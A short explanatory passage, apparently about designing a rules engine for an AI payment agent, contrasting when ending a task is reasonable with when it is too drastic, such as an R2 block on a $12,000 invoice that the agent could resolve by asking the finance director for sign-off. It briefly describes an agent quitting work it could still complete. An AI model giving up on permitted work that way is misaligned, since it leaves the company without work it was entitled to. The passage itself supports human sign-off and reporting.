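Ending the task would be reasonable for the furniture invoice, which the agent can't pay on time without breaking a rule. Ending the task would be too drastic when R2 blocks a $12,000 invoice at 10 a.m., because the agent can still ask the finance director for a sign-off. The company could have the engine return a different message for each rule, so that the agent requests a sign-off after R2 blocks a payment, but stops and reports the invoice to the finance team after R5 does.
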